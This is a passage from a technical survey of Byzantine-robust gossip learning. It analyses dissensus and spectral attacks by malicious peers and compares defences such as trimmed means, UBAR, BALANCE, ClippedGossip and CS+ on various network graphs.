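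So a weak attack does lasting damage here, even though it only delayed agreement in the table above. The gradient steps reopen the gap between honest models in every round, and slower averaging closes less of it.

An attack has to overcome the gradient steps, which pull each model back toward the value its own data favor. In this example, the gap grows without limit once ε exceeds about 1.17. At ε = 1.5, it eventually grows by 20% per round, compared with 33% without training. These thresholds do not apply to neural networks, because their error does not have such a simple shape.

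### Is a complete graph immune?

He and colleagues state that gossip averaging still reaches the correct consensus under a dissensus attack if the graph is fully connected. They conclude that the attack has no effect in a centralized setting and can therefore be used to measure how much harder sparse communication makes the problem.

The claim about complete graphs is wrong if each peer computes its own average. Peers A, B and Z in the example form a complete graph, since each is linked to the other two, and with ε = 1 the honest peers stay at 0 and 10 forever.

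The proof adds up the shifts that the attack causes across all honest peers:

−ε Σ_i Σ_k w_ik (x_k − x_i) = 0

The sum is zero because two honest peers give each other the same weight, so the term for i and k cancels the term for k and i. This proves that the mean of the honest models does not change, but not that any peer reaches it, because each peer receives only its own shift. The cancellation works on any graph with symmetric weights, complete or not, provided that every honest peer has a Byzantine neighbor and the attackers use the same ε for every honest peer.

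The honest peers' distance from their mean is easy to calculate on a complete graph. Suppose h of the n peers are honest and all weights are 1/n. The honest pull then takes each peer a fraction h/n of the way to the honest mean, so one round under attack multiplies its distance from the mean by

1 − (1 − ε) h/n

With 18 honest peers out of 20, this factor is 0.1 for ε = 0, exactly 1 for ε = 1 and 1.45 for ε = 1.5. A complete graph therefore gives no protection under plain averaging. When ε is above 1, it speeds up the separation, because the attack reverses the honest peers' pull on each other, which is strong on a complete graph.

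The conclusion about the centralized setting is still correct, because an honest server returns the same model to everyone.

### Attacking only a few peers

If the attackers reach only some of the honest peers, the honest mean generally moves. For example, peers on the line A–B–C with starting values 0, 3 and 9 agree on 4 when there is no attack. If a Byzantine peer Z is linked only to C, again with a weight of 1/3, and ε = 1, Z keeps C at 9 in every round. A and B continue to average as usual, so they gradually move up until all three peers still agree, but on 9 instead of 4.

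With ε = 1.5, Z first sends 18. C computes (9 + 3 + 18)/3 = 10, while A moves to 1 and B to 4. In the next round Z sends 19, and each honest peer again moves up by 1. The three models keep drifting from their starting values by 1 per round but never get closer together, so the consensus distance stays at 14. This attack needs no equivocation because Z has only one honest neighbor.

The attackers must reach at least two honest peers to hold honest models at fixed, different values, and on some graphs two are enough. In the earlier dumbbell, with one cluster of ten peers at 0 and the other at 1, a single Byzantine peer can do this if it is linked to the two peers that connect the clusters. Each of those two then has eleven neighbors, so every neighbor's weight is 1/12. In every round, the Byzantine peer sends −1 to the connecting peer at 0 and 2 to the one at 1. The peer at 0 computes (1 −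 1)/12 = 0, since its other neighbors all hold 0, and the peer at 1 stays at 1 in the same way. As before, the other eighteen peers receive only their own value, so they don't change either.

Two messages per round thus keep twenty honest peers from ever agreeing. The Byzantine weight is 8% for the two connecting peers and zero for all the others. He and colleagues note that attackers who can choose their positions may spread out or concentrate on such a cut, a small set of links whose removal splits the graph.

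### The dumbbell test

He and colleagues tested the attack on a variant of the dumbbell with eleven honest peers, which trained on handwritten digits for 1,500 rounds. They added between zero and three Byzantine peers at matching positions in the two clusters and set ε to 1.5. They kept the heterogeneity fixed and adjusted the weights to give the honest peers' graph the same spectral gap in every run, so that only the Byzantine weight varied. That weight was at most 1/4 with one attacker, 2/5 with two, and 1/2 with three.

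The honest peers used ClippedGossip instead of plain averaging, so the attack could not simply multiply their distances by a fixed factor. Accuracy still fell significantly as the Byzantine weight increased.

He and colleagues also compared the average of all the honest models with the average within each cluster. At high Byzantine weights, the overall average was less accurate than the cluster averages, a sign that the clusters had stopped cooperating. Two neural networks can solve the same task about equally well with very different parameters, and a network halfway between them may solve it badly. He and colleagues infer that the two clusters were converging to different solutions.

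This result also shows why the attack could do harm even if it left the mean of the honest models unchanged. The mean is a useful model only if the individual models are close to it.

By default, each experiment on handwritten digits was a single run, and this one used one value of ε and one type of graph. The run without attackers shows that the attack caused the drop in accuracy. But no run forced the attackers to send everyone the same message, so the experiment does not show how much of the damage required equivocation.

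### Looking many rounds ahead

Under a rule such as clipping, an attacker cannot make up for a low weight by sending a more distant message, so the direction of each push matters. Gaucher and colleagues worked out which direction increases disagreement the most.

They measure disagreement by adding up w_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖² over the links between honest peers. Let X be the table of honest models, with one row for each peer, and L the Laplacian of the honest peers' graph. E is the table of the attackers' pushes, and η is a step size that sets how far the models move in each round. One round of gossip under attack is then

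X ← X − ηLX + ηE

For small η, the pushes change the next round's disagreement in proportion to ⟨LX, E⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. If each push has a fixed length, this sum is largest when every row of E points in the same direction as the matching row of LX. Row i of LX is Σ_j w_ij (x_i − x_j), the negative of the honest pull on peer i. The dissensus attack therefore causes the most disagreement after a single round.

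But gossip continues after that round, and it removes some kinds of disagreement much faster than others. Any disagreement is a sum of patterns, the eigenvectors of L, and one round of gossip multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue μ by 1 − ημ. In the dumbbell of twenty peers, 86% of a disagreement between the clusters remains after ten rounds, while a pattern that halves every round shrinks to 0.1%.

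An attacker who wants the most disagreement s rounds later should replace LX with

L(I − ηL)^(2s+1) X

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a table unchanged. This multiplies each pattern by μ(1 − ημ)^(2s+1). As s grows, the pattern with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, μ2, comes to dominate all the others.

That pattern is called the Fiedler vector. It assigns a number e_i to each honest peer, and peers that are far apart in the graph tend to get very different numbers. Dividing the peers by the sign of their numbers typically splits the graph where its connections are weakest. In the dumbbell, the numbers are positive in one cluster and negative in the other.

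The Spectral Heterogeneity attack of Gaucher and colleagues pushes each honest peer i in the direction

a_i = e_i Σ_k e_k x_k

The sum is the same for every peer and describes how the models on the two sides currently differ. Peers with positive e_i move one way along this difference, and those with negative e_i move the opposite way. Like the dissensus attack, this attack needs a different message for each recipient, but the attackers must also know the structure of the whole honest graph.

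If three peers form the line A–B–C, with values of 0, 3 and 9 and link weights of 1/3, the dissensus attack pushes them in the proportions −1, −1 and 2. The spectral attack instead pushes A down and C up by equal amounts and does not push B, because the graph's Fiedler vector is proportional to 1, 0 and −1.

The dissensus push is the sum of two patterns:

(−1, −1, 2) = (−1.5, 0, 1.5) + (0.5, −1, 0.5)

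The first pattern is the one the spectral attack uses, and one round of gossip reduces it by a third. One round removes the second pattern completely, because the three values average to zero everywhere. A quarter of the dissensus push, measured by squared length, goes into this second pattern and is wasted.

The difference can be much larger on a dumbbell graph. When every honest peer in one cluster holds 0 and every honest peer in the other holds 1, only the two connecting peers have an honest neighbor with a different model. The dissensus attack therefore pushes only those two and sends any other peer its own model back. The spectral attack pushes every honest peer that has a Byzantine neighbor. If a defense limits the length of each push and every honest peer has a Byzantine neighbor, the spectral attack can make twenty pushes per round, compared with two for the dissensus attack.

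### Comparing the attacks

The length of the push also matters in experiments. Gaucher and colleagues warn that a badly designed attack can make a trimming rule look safer than it is. If the Byzantine messages are too extreme, the rule discards all of them, and training continues as if there were no attack. The zero-sum attack sends very large messages, so the success of trimmed means against it is weak evidence that they would resist a more careful attacker.

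Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, matched the size of the attack messages to the defense when they compared attacks on a complete graph of 20 peers. They set the messages just inside the cutoff for trimming and made them arbitrarily large for clipping, which shortens them anyway. They varied the share of Byzantine peers from run to run. Each honest peer started with five random numbers, and the peers then averaged for 30 rounds without any training. The researchers repeated this 200 times and measured the squared distance of the honest values from their original mean, divided by that distance at the start. A result above 1 meant that the peers would have done better not to communicate.

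The comparison included the dissensus attack, the spectral attack, and a "consensus" attack, which pushes every honest peer in the same fixed direction. As a baseline, the Byzantine peers sent each neighbor's own model back to it. The spectral and consensus attacks did significantly more damage than the dissensus attack against several versions of clipping and trimming.

The spectral attack's greater damage in this test does not show that looking many rounds ahead made it stronger. On a complete graph with equal weights, every pattern of disagreement shrinks at the same rate, so there is no weakest cut and no unique Fiedler vector. The attacker's best direction is therefore the same for one round as for many, and the derivation gives the dissensus attack again. The spectral formula still uses a single eigenvector, which here is one of many equally good ways to split the peers. It pushes all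 the peers along one line, whereas the dissensus attack pushes each peer away from the mean in its own direction. The difference in damage must come from this choice and from how the experimenters scaled the messages.

The measure of damage also mixes two kinds of error. Honest peers can end up far from their original mean because they disagree with one another or because they agree on a wrong value. The consensus attack is designed to cause the second error, and it was among the most damaging. In another run, on a complete graph with 16 honest peers and two Byzantine ones, Gaucher and colleagues tracked the two errors separately under this attack. With the rules that set a clipping or trimming limit for each peer, the honest peers agreed on a value, but it had moved away from the correct one. Gaucher and colleagues report that the other attacks would lead to the same conclusion.

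A sparse graph is a better test of the spectral attack. In the same paper, they arranged 15 honest peers in a torus and added a sixteenth with links to all of them. Each honest peer also had two Byzantine neighbors. The spectral attack was the only one that disrupted the version of clipping that He and colleagues use in practice. This is what the theory predicts, since some disagreements on this graph last longer than others. (The abstract of the journal version, by Gaucher, Hendrikx and Dieuleveut (2026), no longer mentions the design of attacks.)

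The 2025 paper by Gaucher and colleagues adds tests in which the peers train neural networks. In one, 26 honest peers formed two fully connected groups of 13, and each peer also had links to eight peers in the other group. After 300 rounds of training on handwritten digits, the spectral attack had disrupted ClippedGossip and two other averaging rules more than the dissensus attack had. A fourth rule was highly resilient. Each result comes from a single run. In a similar test on CIFAR-10 photographs, Gaucher and colleagues report both training loss and accuracy on new images, because one sometimes changed without the other, particularly under these two attacks.

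## Why do rules that filter each neighborhood miss these attacks?

Most defenses against Byzantine participants come from federated learning, where a server applies a robust averaging rule to the updates it receives. Without a server, each peer can apply the same rule to its neighbors' messages. This stops many crude attacks but has four weaknesses against equivocation and dissensus. A peer cannot compare the messages it receives with those its neighbors receive. Limiting each peer's error does not keep the peers' models close to one another. Filters remove honest models that differ from the majority. Finally, attackers who are rare in the whole network can outnumber the honest peers around a single victim.

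### Four local filters

Suppose a peer holds n models, x_1 to x_n, counting its own, and expects up to f of them to be Byzantine.

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean handles each parameter separately. It drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest:

TM_k = Σ_j x_jk / (n − 2f)

Here k is the parameter's position in the list, and the sum runs over the values that remain. The coordinate-wise median is the extreme case because it keeps only the middle of each list.

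The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the models:

GM = argmin_v Σ_j ‖v − x_j‖

Krum returns one of the models unchanged, choosing the one in the tightest group:

Krum = argmin over x_j of Σ_m ‖x_j − x_m‖²

where m runs over the n − f − 2 models closest to x_j.

If f is 1 and the models are the single numbers 0, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the plain average is 21.8, while all three filters return 3.

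UBAR, which Guo and colleagues called MOZI in an earlier version, also uses the peer's own model and data. First, the peer keeps the neighbors whose models are closest to its own. The number it keeps is the number of neighbors it believes to be honest. Then it tests those models on a random batch of its own data and keeps the ones whose loss is no higher than its own model's. (If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest loss.) The update is

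x_i ← α x_i + (1 − α) Σ_j x_j / s − η g_i

where the sum runs over the s surviving neighbors and α is the weight the peer gives its own model. Suppose the peer in the example holds 3, believes three of its four neighbors to be honest, and has data that favor 5. It drops 100 for its distance and then 0 and 2 for their loss, so only 4 survives. With α = 0.5, the peer moves to 3.5 before its gradient step.

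### Conflicting messages look normal where they arrive

The first three filters use only the models in one neighborhood, so an attacker can send each recipient a value typical of that recipient's neighborhood.

For example, honest peer A holds 0 and has honest neighbors at −1 and 1. Honest peer B holds 10 and has honest neighbors at 9 and 11. A and B are linked to each other and to a Byzantine peer Z, and both use the trimmed mean with f = 1. Z sends −1 to A and 11 to B, copying one of each recipient's honest neighbors. A now has −1, −1, 0, 1 and 10. It drops one −1 and the 10, and the rest average 0. B has 0, 9, 10, 11 and 11. It drops the 0 and one 11, and the rest average 10. Neither peer moves, because each has discarded the only message that could have brought it closer to the other.

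This depends on equivocation. If Z had to send A and B the same number, the gap between them would shrink from 10 to somewhere between 6 and 6.33, whatever number Z chose. With Krum, the conflicting messages do more harm because a duplicated value looks like the center of a group. A would adopt −1 and B would adopt 11, widening the gap to 12.

A and B could expose Z by comparing what it sent them, but neither gossip averaging nor UBAR includes such a step. Guo and colleagues tested UBAR against attackers that broadcast their models to all neighbors, so its good results don't show whether it can withstand attackers that send conflicting messages.

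A Byzantine message can even look more normal than an honest one. In a small averaging test by He and colleagues, two honest peers held 0 and two held 200. Two Byzantine peers attached to the middle of the group used the dissensus attack at a low strength, ε = 0.05. If all the links had equal weight, the middle peer at 0 would receive about −10 from an attacker and 200 from the honest peer on the other side. Neither the median nor the ordinary trimmed mean brought the two pairs any closer.

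### Small errors can leave peers far apart

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, a 2026 paper on training with a server, describes the usual standard for a robust rule, which is that its output must stay within a bounded distance of the honest average. The paper can rely on that standard because a server computes one output and every participant receives it. Without a server, every peer has its own output and its own error. Two peers that are each within 1 of the same average can be 2 apart, and on a sparse graph their neighborhoods don't have the same average.

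In the dumbbell with ten peers at 0 and ten at 1, small errors are enough to keep the clusters at those values forever, even without attackers. Suppose every peer uses the median. The connecting peer in the first cluster has ten 0s, counting its own, and one 1. It computes 0, while a plain average would give 1/11, so its error is about 0.09. The connecting peer in the other cluster makes an error of the same size, and the remaining eighteen peers make none.

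Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, make the gap between the two standards precise. They describe a filter by a number ρ. Its output may miss a weighted average of the peer's honest inputs by at most ρ times the distance from that average to the farthest honest input. In the dumbbell example, ρ is only 0.1. But their proof that honest peers come together requires

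ρ < (1 − λ)/4

where λ measures how much disagreement can remain after one round of ideal averaging among honest peers. It is 0 when one round always produces agreement. On the dumbbell it is 1, so the proof does not cover any filter there, however small its error.

The condition is strict. If honest peers give each other equal weights, λ is at least twice the share of honest peers that any one of them isn't linked to, so the proof applies only if every honest peer is linked to at least about half of the others. *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a similar condition, in which the limit on ρ also falls with the square root of the number of honest peers. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so peers that violate them may still agree.

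Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, show that many rules designed for servers fail to bring peers to agreement even when no peer is Byzantine. They also point to a separate problem, which can distort the result when the peers do agree. Plain gossip keeps the mean fixed, but a filter can let one peer influence another without being influenced in return. Suppose the peers on the line A–B–C start at 0, 3 and 9, and each repeatedly takes the median of its own value and its neighbors' values. B always has the middle value, so it never moves. A goes to 1.5 and then 2.25, C goes to 6 and then 4.5, and all three converge to 3 instead of the mean, 4. In training, the shared model would suit B's data and neglect the others'.

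In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, ten honest and two Byzantine peers formed a random graph in which each pair had a 70% chance of being linked. The honest peers had dissimilar data, and the attackers reversed the signs of their models. The median, the geometric median and Krum all performed poorly, although each works well with a central server.

### Filters discard honest minorities

A filter cannot tell a dishonest outlier from an honest peer with unusual data. This does harm even with a server. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) notes that robust rules introduce a bias, compared with plain averaging, when every participant is honest. The harm can be much greater on a sparse graph, because the outlier may be a peer's only source of information about the rest of the network.

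He et al. tested this without attackers on the dumbbell of twenty peers, with the digits 0 to 4 in one cluster and 5 to 9 in the other. After 900 rounds, they measured the accuracy of the first cluster's average model on all ten digits. With the trimmed mean, the geometric median and UBAR, accuracy was stuck at 50%, which is what a model would score if it had learned only its own cluster's digits. Plain gossip did much better, as did ClippedGossip, which shortens distant messages instead of discarding them.

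The model that crosses the link between the clusters is an outlier because it comes from different data, and the peer that receives it compares it with ten models from its own cluster. UBAR's loss test adds to the problem, since a model trained on the digits 5 to 9 does badly on a batch of 0s to 4s. There were no attackers in this test, but He and colleagues must still have set the trimmed mean to drop some values, because a trimmed mean that drops nothing is a plain average. The loss of accuracy therefore came from the defense itself.

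They then tried two remedies. One was bucketing, in which a peer puts the models it receives into random groups, here pairs, averages each group and passes the averages to the filter. The other was adding a second random link between the clusters.

| Change | Trimmed mean | Geometric median | UBAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Bucketing | Above 50% | About 1 point higher | Almost unchanged |
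| Second link | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both | Above 50% | Above 50% | Above 50% |

Bucketing helps because averaging an outlier with an ordinary model halves its distance from the rest, so for some parameters it no longer has the most extreme value. Bucketing also brings Byzantine models closer to the rest. If two of ten inputs are Byzantine, pairing the inputs at random can contaminate two of the five averages, which raises the attackers' share from 20% to 40%.

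The second link sped up plain gossip but did not help the filters, probably because a random link usually joins two other peers. Each connecting peer still has only one neighbor in the other cluster, and its filter discards that neighbor's model. The r-robustness condition of LeBlanc and colleagues captures this difference, but the spectral gap does not. Their trimming filter needs at least one peer with two neighbors in the other cluster to tolerate one Byzantine peer.

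Similar data do not guarantee agreement either. He and colleagues repeated the attack-free dumbbell test with CIFAR-10 photographs, giving every peer data from the same distribution. With the trimmed mean and the geometric median, the average model within each cluster was more than 80% accurate, but the average model across both clusters was less than 30% accurate. Each cluster had found its own good solution, which is enough for a peer that only wants an accurate model, but the network had failed to train a common one. These dumbbell results come from single runs, though the differences are large.

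Filters can also discard useful models when there is no thin link. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 20 honest peers, each with ten neighbors, on handwritten digits. In one setting, about 80% of each peer's data came from a single digit and the rest from the other digits. In a harsher one, each peer had only three of the ten digits. The table gives the error rate of the worst peer, averaged over ten runs.

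| Rule | Mostly one digit | Only three digits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10% | 10% |
| Trimmed mean | 11% | 17% |
| Krum | 10% | 46% |
| UBAR | 14% | 42% |
| Median | 14% | 56% |

A peer that trained alone on three digits would get about 70% of the test wrong, so the filters let some information from other peers through. But they also blocked a lot of it, on a graph where every peer was linked to more than half of the others.

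Filtering can sometimes do more harm than the attacker. Peng and colleagues gave each of ten peers a single digit and reversed the labels of one peer, so that 0s were marked as 9s, 1s as 8s and so on. On a "fan" graph, where the nine honest peers form a line, five robust rules, including the trimmed mean, did much worse than plain averaging. When all peers had similar data, every rule did well. These results don't mean that peers should go without protection. The poisoned peer followed the protocol and sent everyone the same model, and plain averaging has no such advantage against an attacker that can send anything.

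### A few attackers can be a local majority

Trimmed means and medians fail when Byzantine models outnumber honest ones. A server needs an honest majority among all participants, but peers that filter separately need one in every neighborhood.

Lie He and colleagues tested what happens when a single neighborhood loses its honest majority. They placed five honest peers with similar data on a ring and attached two Byzantine peers to each. Every honest peer had three honest models, including its own, and two Byzantine ones. Under a dissensus attack with ε = 1.5, the trimmed mean and the geometric median sometimes withstood the attack. The researchers then attached a third Byzantine peer to one honest peer, giving it three models of each kind. This ruined training for the entire ring with either rule.

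The damage can spread because a corrupted peer acts like another attacker. Each of its two honest neighbors now has only two good models and three bad ones, two from its own Byzantine neighbors and one from the corrupted peer.

The ring had eleven Byzantine peers and only five honest ones, so this test does not show that a global minority can take over a neighborhood. But this can happen by chance. Suppose 20% of 1,000 peers are Byzantine and links form at random. If each peer has four neighbors, an honest peer has a 2.7% chance that three or four of them are Byzantine. About 22 of the 800 honest peers would then have more Byzantine models than honest ones. With 20 neighbors each, the expected number is less than one. An adversary that can choose its positions can create these local majorities deliberately.

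The trimmed mean can fail even before the attackers have a majority, because it drops only f values from each end, where f is the number of Byzantine neighbors the peer expects. A peer with four neighbors in a network that is 20% Byzantine would reasonably set f to 1. But 18% of the honest peers would have two or more Byzantine neighbors, and at least one Byzantine value could survive the trimming. Setting f to 2 leaves only the median of the five values, so the peer discards more honest information.

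The same concentration occurs in the fan graph of Peng and colleagues, where the poisoned peer is a tenth of the network but supplies a third of the inputs at each end of the line. They prove that when data are very dissimilar, the worst-case error of the trimmed mean and similar rules grows at least with the square of the largest poisoned share in any neighborhood. The error of plain averaging under label poisoning grows with the square of the poisoned share of the whole network. Leaving constants aside, squaring a third instead of a tenth makes the error about eleven times larger.

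### BALANCE and what it guarantees

One way to avoid being outvoted is not to count votes. UBAR takes a step in this direction by measuring distances from the peer's own model, which no attacker can replace, but it still needs an estimate of how many neighbors are honest. BALANCE, the rule that Fang and colleagues propose, drops that requirement. In round t of T, peer i accepts a neighbor's model x_j if

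‖x_i − x_j‖ ≤ r e^(−κt/T) ‖x_i‖

The peer averages the models it accepts and mixes the result with its own model, which it gives a weight of α. With the paper's settings, r = 0.3 and κ = 1, a neighbor's model may initially differ from the peer's own by up to 30% of the length of the peer's model. By the end of training, this limit falls to 11%.

With BALANCE, the worst peer had an error rate of 10% in both of the attack-free settings above. In the milder setting, where four of the 20 peers were Byzantine, Fang and colleagues also ran a dissensus attack. The worst peer's error rose to 91% with plain averaging, 87% with the median and 86% with the trimmed mean, but stayed at 10% with BALANCE. In another test, where 80% of the peers were Byzantine, BALANCE withstood an attack designed against it.

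The theory is much weaker than these results. For neural networks, the theorem limits the average squared gradient at each honest peer, and a small gradient means that training has nearly settled. The part of the limit that comes from accepting other peers' models is

4 r G R (1 − α) / η

where G is the largest possible gradient, R is the largest possible length of a model and η is the step size. This term is zero when α = 1, which means that the peer ignores everyone else. So the theorem limits the harm that communication can do, but does not show that communication helps. It also assumes that all honest peers draw their data from the same distribution, in which case a peer could reach a similar guarantee alone. In practice communication did help: peers that trained alone had a worst error of 29%.

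The limit may also be too loose to be useful. The theorem already assumes that the squared gradient never exceeds G², so the limit is informative only if the added term is smaller than G². With the settings for handwritten digits (r = 0.3, α = 0.5 and η = 0.0003), that requires G to be more than 2,000 times R.

The theorem does not limit the distance between peers' models. A related theorem implies agreement indirectly when the error has a single lowest point and curves upward around it, as in simple regression, because models that are all close to that point are close to one another. Neural networks can settle at many different points, so the first theorem allows outcomes like the two CIFAR-10 clusters, each with a good model that did not mix with the other's. Fang and colleagues report that the peers' final models were close together in their experiments, but they tested regular, random,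 small-world, ring and complete graphs, not a dumbbell. If two clusters with different data drifted apart by more than the acceptance limit, the connecting peers would reject each other's models, and the shrinking limit would make it harder for the clusters to reconnect.

BALANCE doesn't detect equivocation either. It rejects a dissensus message that is too far from the recipient's model, but an attacker could send each neighbor a different model that stays within the limit. The attack designed against BALANCE makes small changes to honest models, and Fang and colleagues judge its success by accuracy, not by how far apart the peers' models end up.

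### When local filters are enough

The r-robustness result of LeBlanc and colleagues shows that local filters can defeat equivocation on a dense enough graph. Filters have also worked in experiments on graphs without a severe bottleneck. In one study, He and colleagues tested four attacks adapted from federated learning on a torus with nine honest peers and a small-world graph with ten, adding two attackers to each. Although the peers had dissimilar data, the geometric median performed very well, second only to ClippedGossip. In the dissensus test by Fang and colleagues, where every peer had ten neighbors, the worst error was 15% with Krum and 23% with UBAR. Both errors were lower than the 29% from training alone and far lower than the trimmed mean's error on the same graph.

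When peers have similar data, a filter's mistakes do little harm, because a discarded honest model contains little that the peer could not learn elsewhere. Peng and colleagues found that with similar data every rule stayed close to the accuracy of attack-free training, even on a line network where the poisoned peer cut the honest peers off from one another, because each honest peer had enough data to do well by itself. Similar data protect accuracy, but the CIFAR-10 test showed that they do not ensure a common model.

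The case for a local filter is therefore strongest when the data are similar, the graph is dense and every peer has an honest majority around it. A peer can count its neighbors but usually cannot check how many are honest. Guo and colleagues suggest that a peer that doesn't know should assume it has only one honest neighbor. Under that assumption, UBAR keeps only the neighbor's model closest to the peer's own in each round and discards what the others have learned.

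## Which averaging rules keep honest peers together, and up to what limit?

Local filters compare a peer's incoming models with one another and can discard honest outliers. The rules with proofs for sparse graphs instead center on the peer's own model. The peer subtracts its own model from each neighbor's, limits the influence of the largest differences, and adds the result to its own model.

### Adding differences instead of averaging models

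Gaucher and colleagues put all of these rules in one form:

x_i ← x_i + η F(x_j − x_i, for all neighbors j)

The function F combines the differences using the mixing weights, and η sets how far the model moves. If F is the plain weighted sum, the update is gossip averaging. A robust F has to stay close to the weighted sum over the honest neighbors, even though the peer doesn't know which neighbors those are.

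Switching to differences does not help by itself. The median of the differences is the median of the models minus x_i, so with η = 1 a peer that adds it to x_i ends up at the same median as before. The benefit depends on how F treats long differences and on how large its error is relative to the distances between the peer and its honest neighbors.

### ClippedGossip

The first rule of this kind with a convergence rate for general graphs was ClippedGossip. He and colleagues define it as

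x_i ← x_i + Σ_j w_ij Clip(x_j − x_i, τ_i)

Clip(z, τ) = z · min(1, τ/‖z‖)

A neighbor whose model is within the clipping radius τ_i of peer i's model counts in full. A more distant neighbor still pulls peer i toward its model, but only as strongly as if it were at distance τ_i. An honest model from a different cluster therefore has some effect as long as the radius is above zero. A Byzantine neighbor j can move peer i by at most w_ij τ_i in a round.

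Let D be the consensus distance before a round and b the largest Byzantine weight of any honest peer. With a suitable radius, the average squared distance of the honest models from their old mean is, after the round, at most

(1 − γ + c√b)² D

Here γ is the gap of the honest peers' graph, as He and colleagues define it. Without attackers, the formula reduces to (1 − γ)² D, as in ordinary gossip. Attackers add the c√b term and can also shift the mean by a squared distance of at most c²bD. Peers that already agree (D = 0) therefore continue to agree.

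The theorem leaves c unspecified, but the proof gives c = √32, or about 5.7. With that value, the formula guarantees progress only if b is below γ²/32, which is about 3% on a complete graph. On the torus of nine peers, where the gap is 0.131, the limit is 0.05%, but a single Byzantine neighbor has a weight of about 17%. He et al. say ClippedGossip is provably robust with a gap of 0.35 and a Byzantine weight of 10%, but with the constant from their proof, that gap allows a weight of only 0.4%.

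For training, they combine the rule with momentum, which means that each peer steps along a running average of its gradients. This averages out random noise that an attacker could hide in. If b is at most a constant times γ², the average squared gradient at the mean honest model falls to the order of

b ζ² / γ²

and the theorem does not promise anything lower. The consensus distance falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. The remaining error disappears when all peers have the same data, since ζ² is then zero. For dissimilar data the gap matters a great deal, because 1/γ² is about 72 times larger on the dumbbell of twenty peers than on the torus.

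### A radius that no peer can compute

All of this assumes a particular radius:

τ_i = √( Σ_k w_ik ‖x_i − x_k‖² / b_i )

The sum includes only the honest neighbors. In their 2024 paper, Gaucher and colleagues object that a peer would have to know which neighbors are honest, which it doesn't know under the threat model. The formula in the proof also uses expected values, so the peer would need to know how noisy its neighbors' gradients are.

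For practical use, He and colleagues propose an adaptive radius. The peer sorts the models by distance from its own, keeps the closest ones up to a total weight of 1 − b, and computes

τ_i = √( Σ_j w_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖² )

over those. They describe the result as slightly smaller than the proven radius. But the formula also lacks the division by b_i, and with a Byzantine weight of 10% that alone makes the radius about three times smaller. No theorem covers this version.

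Researchers disagree about how much the choice of clipping radius matters. Gaucher and colleagues call it a very sensitive parameter, but He and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed when they tried fixed radii from 0.1 to 10 on a dumbbell network with five honest peers and one Byzantine peer in each cluster. The adaptive radius also did well. The dumbbell test used three attacks from federated learning, none designed to drive honest peers apart, so it doesn't show how much the radius matters under dissensus attacks. Even the ideal radius failed under the attacks of Raynal and colleagues.

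### Two worlds that look the same

He and colleagues also argue that no rule can succeed on every connected graph, however few links the attackers have. Their example is a dumbbell-shaped graph with clusters A and B. A single Byzantine peer has one link to each cluster, and every peer in A holds 0.

In the first world, every peer in B also holds 0. The Byzantine peer pretends to connect to a third cluster, a copy of B in which every peer holds 1. In the second world, the peers in B hold 1, and the Byzantine peer pretends to connect to a cluster in which every peer holds 0. The honest average is 0 in the first world and 0.5 in the second.

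In both worlds, the peers in A see one link to a cluster of 0s and one link to a cluster of 1s. Because the attacker knows the algorithm, it can continue the simulation for as many rounds as necessary. Any value a peer in A settles on is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the two worlds. The attacker has 2 of the 93 links when each cluster has ten peers, and 2 of 9,903 when each has a hundred.

The argument holds only if the attacker can invent a whole cluster. If the peers had a trusted list of members and could check signatures, A could find out that one of the clusters has no real members. He et al. exclude this because they consider a list known to everyone impossible on general graphs. The argument holds without equivocation. The Byzantine peer can send A and B the same messages, so forcing it to send everyone identical messages would not help.

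The example from He and colleagues is too extreme to support their conclusion that the condition on b cannot be improved. With clusters of ten, the Byzantine weight in the example is at least 8%, while their theorem covers only weights below 0.001% on such a graph. The example does not test the wide range in between, where the 2025 analysis by Gaucher and colleagues found considerable room to improve the condition.

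### Robust summation

Write z_j for the difference x_j − x_i. Gaucher and colleagues call F a robust summation if

‖F − Σ_k w_ik z_k‖² ≤ ρ b Σ_k w_ik ‖z_k‖²

where k runs over the honest neighbors. This has to hold whichever neighbors are honest, provided that the others have a total weight of at most b. The number ρ describes the quality of the rule, and smaller is better.

The right-hand side is useful because of what happens when one adds it up over all honest peers. The total is 2ρb times the disagreement across the honest links, which is the same quantity that drives gossip averaging. The harm and the benefit are then in the same units, on any graph. After one round, the average squared distance from the old honest mean is at most

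(1 − η(μ2 − 2ρb)) D

for any η up to one divided by the largest eigenvalue of the honest graph's Laplacian. Gossip contributes μ2, the attackers take away up to 2ρb, and the peers make progress if 2ρb is less than μ2.

The median fails this test on the dumbbell. Its error at the link between the clusters is only 0.09, but the squared error there is about twelve times what the condition allows.

The weights in this framework can be any positive numbers. If every link has weight 1, b is the largest number of Byzantine neighbors any honest peer has, but choosing η then requires global information about the graph. With Metropolis–Hastings weights, η = 1/2 always works.

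### CS+ and geometric trimming

CS+, the rule that Gaucher and colleagues recommend, is a clipped sum with a radius that a peer can compute. The radius is the largest τ for which the differences of length τ or more have a total weight of at least 2b. With equal weights and one Byzantine neighbor, the peer clips every difference to at most the length of the second-longest one.

The rule clips a total weight of 2b because Byzantine neighbors account for at most b of it, so at least b is honest. Clipping introduces an error by shortening the honest differences, and the attackers can add an error of at most bτ. Since the clipped honest weight is at least b, the two errors together are no larger than the weighted sum of the lengths of the clipped honest differences before clipping. That weight is also at most 2b, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ρ = 2. If the peer could clip exactly b of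 honest weight, ρ would be 1, but that again requires knowing who is honest.

Geometric trimming removes the longest differences, up to a total weight of b, and adds up the rest. If a Byzantine difference is kept, the peer must have removed at least as much honest weight, and the removed differences are at least as long as the kept one. The error can therefore be twice the contribution of the removed honest differences, and ρ is 4.

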